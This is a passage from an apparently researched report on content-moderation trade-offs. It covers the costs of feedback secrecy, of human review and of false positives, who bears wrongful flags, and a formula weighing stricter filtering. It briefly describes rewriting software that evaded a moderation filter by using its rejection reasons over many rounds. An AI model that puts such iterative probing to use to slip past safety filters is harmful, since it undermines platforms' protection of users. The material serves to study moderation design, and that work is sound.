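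Account checks can also work without examining content, as Twitch's repeated bans of Shukla and colleagues' test accounts suggest. These checks are weaker against spammers who hijack ordinary accounts, as some did on Baidu Tieba.

Platforms can also limit what uploaders learn from a rejection. Kaushik and colleagues saw Roblox players try other versions of a message after the filter replaced blocked words with hash symbols. The study had no comparison group whose messages disappeared without explanation, so it can't show how much the symbols contributed to these new attempts.

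The jump in misses in *EvoHarmBench* doesn't isolate the effect of feedback either, because the rewriting software received written reasons and had many rounds to use them. Repeating the test with the same number of rounds but only pass-or-block verdicts would show how much the reasons helped. Lowd and Meek's theory suggests that verdicts alone would still reveal a lot about the filter.

Secrecy about filter decisions makes it harder for honest users to fix a post or file an appeal, because they need to know what went wrong. The TikTok creators interviewed by Klug and colleagues were already disguising permitted words based on guesses about the filters, so less feedback could lead to more coded language.

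### Human review

People can recognise many disguises that software misses, but their time is expensive. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared multimodal models with human reviewers on brand safety, the task of deciding whether content is suitable to appear beside advertising. Every model was much cheaper than the reviewers. The best models had an F1 score of 0.91, and one of them cost $28 for the whole test. The paper describes systems that combine models and people as promising. Mistakes matter less in brand safety than in removal, however, because the post usually stays online.

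The amount of human review depends heavily on the false positive rate. If a platform receives 10 million permitted uploads a day, a rise from 1.6% to 8.2% increases wrongful flags from 160,000 to 820,000 a day. At 30 seconds each, reviewing the extra 660,000 would take nearly 690 reviewers working eight hours a day.

Disguised posts can take much longer to review. The professionals who annotated posts for *EvoHarmBench* each completed about 100 a day. At that pace, reviewing the extra flags would require 6,600 people. Reviewers who only had to give a verdict would be faster, because the annotators also had to write down each post's plain meaning and how its author had disguised it.

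Platforms can save this labour by acting on flags automatically, but then users have permitted videos removed by mistake. Someone who posts one permitted video a day would lose about 6 a year at a false positive rate of 1.6%, and about 30 at 8.2%.

### Who bears the wrongful flags

An average rate hides large differences between users. Vidgen and colleagues summarise earlier research that traces many false alarms to training data in which words such as "gay" appear disproportionately in toxic posts. Classifiers trained on this data treat the word itself as evidence of abuse. Many also flag slurs regardless of context, including when people argue against hatred or use a term their own group has reclaimed. In one classifier for prejudice against East Asians, 29% of the errors involved harmless and hateful posts with similar wording.

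Later tests found the same pattern with reclaimed slurs in HateCheck and with educational statements that Twitch's AutoMod blocked. People who discuss their own identity or respond to abuse are therefore wrongly flagged more often than average. A stricter filter could make this worse even if its overall false positive rate looked acceptable.

Newer models may reduce these errors. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* found that general-purpose models outperformed deployed moderation systems. It leaves open whether the models' errors vary with who writes a post or whom it targets, which researchers still have to measure. It also notes that such differences could come from the model itself, the platform's rules or the example decisions in the model's instructions.

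A test with too few harmless items can hide wrongful flags. Górski and colleagues used a Polish benchmark of 520 adversarial requests, 97% of which counted as crime. A classifier that labelled everything as crime would have had an F1 score of 0.91 when all labels were pooled. When they used this benchmark to choose thresholds, their own classifier flagged every safe text as crime. Adding safe text to the data used to choose thresholds fixed the problem, but the classifier then caught fewer adversarial requests.

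### Whether to filter more strictly

Suppose a countermeasure raises the share of disguised violations caught by Δ*r* and the false positive rate by Δ*f*. If there are *D* disguised violations and *N* permitted uploads, then

extra wrongful flags per additional violation caught = (*N* × Δ*f*) / (*D* × Δ*r*).

The table applies this formula to the two SmuggleBench trials, for 10 million permitted uploads. The trials used different models, so the columns compare the methods only roughly.

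| Disguised violations | Training on disguised images | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 810 | 3,750 |
| 10,000 | 81 | 375 |
| 100,000 | 8 | 38 |

Supporters of stricter filtering can argue that stopping one serious harm justifies 81 wrongful flags. If a flag only delays a message until someone checks it, each honest user suffers a small inconvenience, while no appeal can undo the harm to a child who has been groomed. Waiting for more certainty can also let harmful material through. Facebook's software didn't recognise the Christchurch broadcast partly because the company was reluctant to flag thousands of harmless game streams.

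The same figures are also part of the case against the stricter filter, because deleting 81 permitted posts to remove one disguised swear word is hard to justify, especially if the deleted posts come disproportionately from people who already face abuse. Delays can also do real harm, since a comment on current events may no longer matter a few days later. Uploaders of harmful material can adapt to the stricter filter, which reduces its benefit, while honest users who don't know how to adapt continue to have their posts blocked. Honest users who do learn may adopt coded language, which makes them harder to distinguish from people disguising harmful material.

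The disagreement narrows when platforms set strictness separately for each kind of harm and each response. A platform can use a low threshold for sending possible grooming to a reviewer and a high one for deleting profanity automatically. Finding enough reviewers is difficult, however. In the example with 820,000 wrongful flags a day, 500 reviewers who took 30 seconds per post could clear 480,000 a day. The queue would grow by at least 340,000 posts every day, and the initially short delay would grow until it had much the same effect as removal for many permitted posts.
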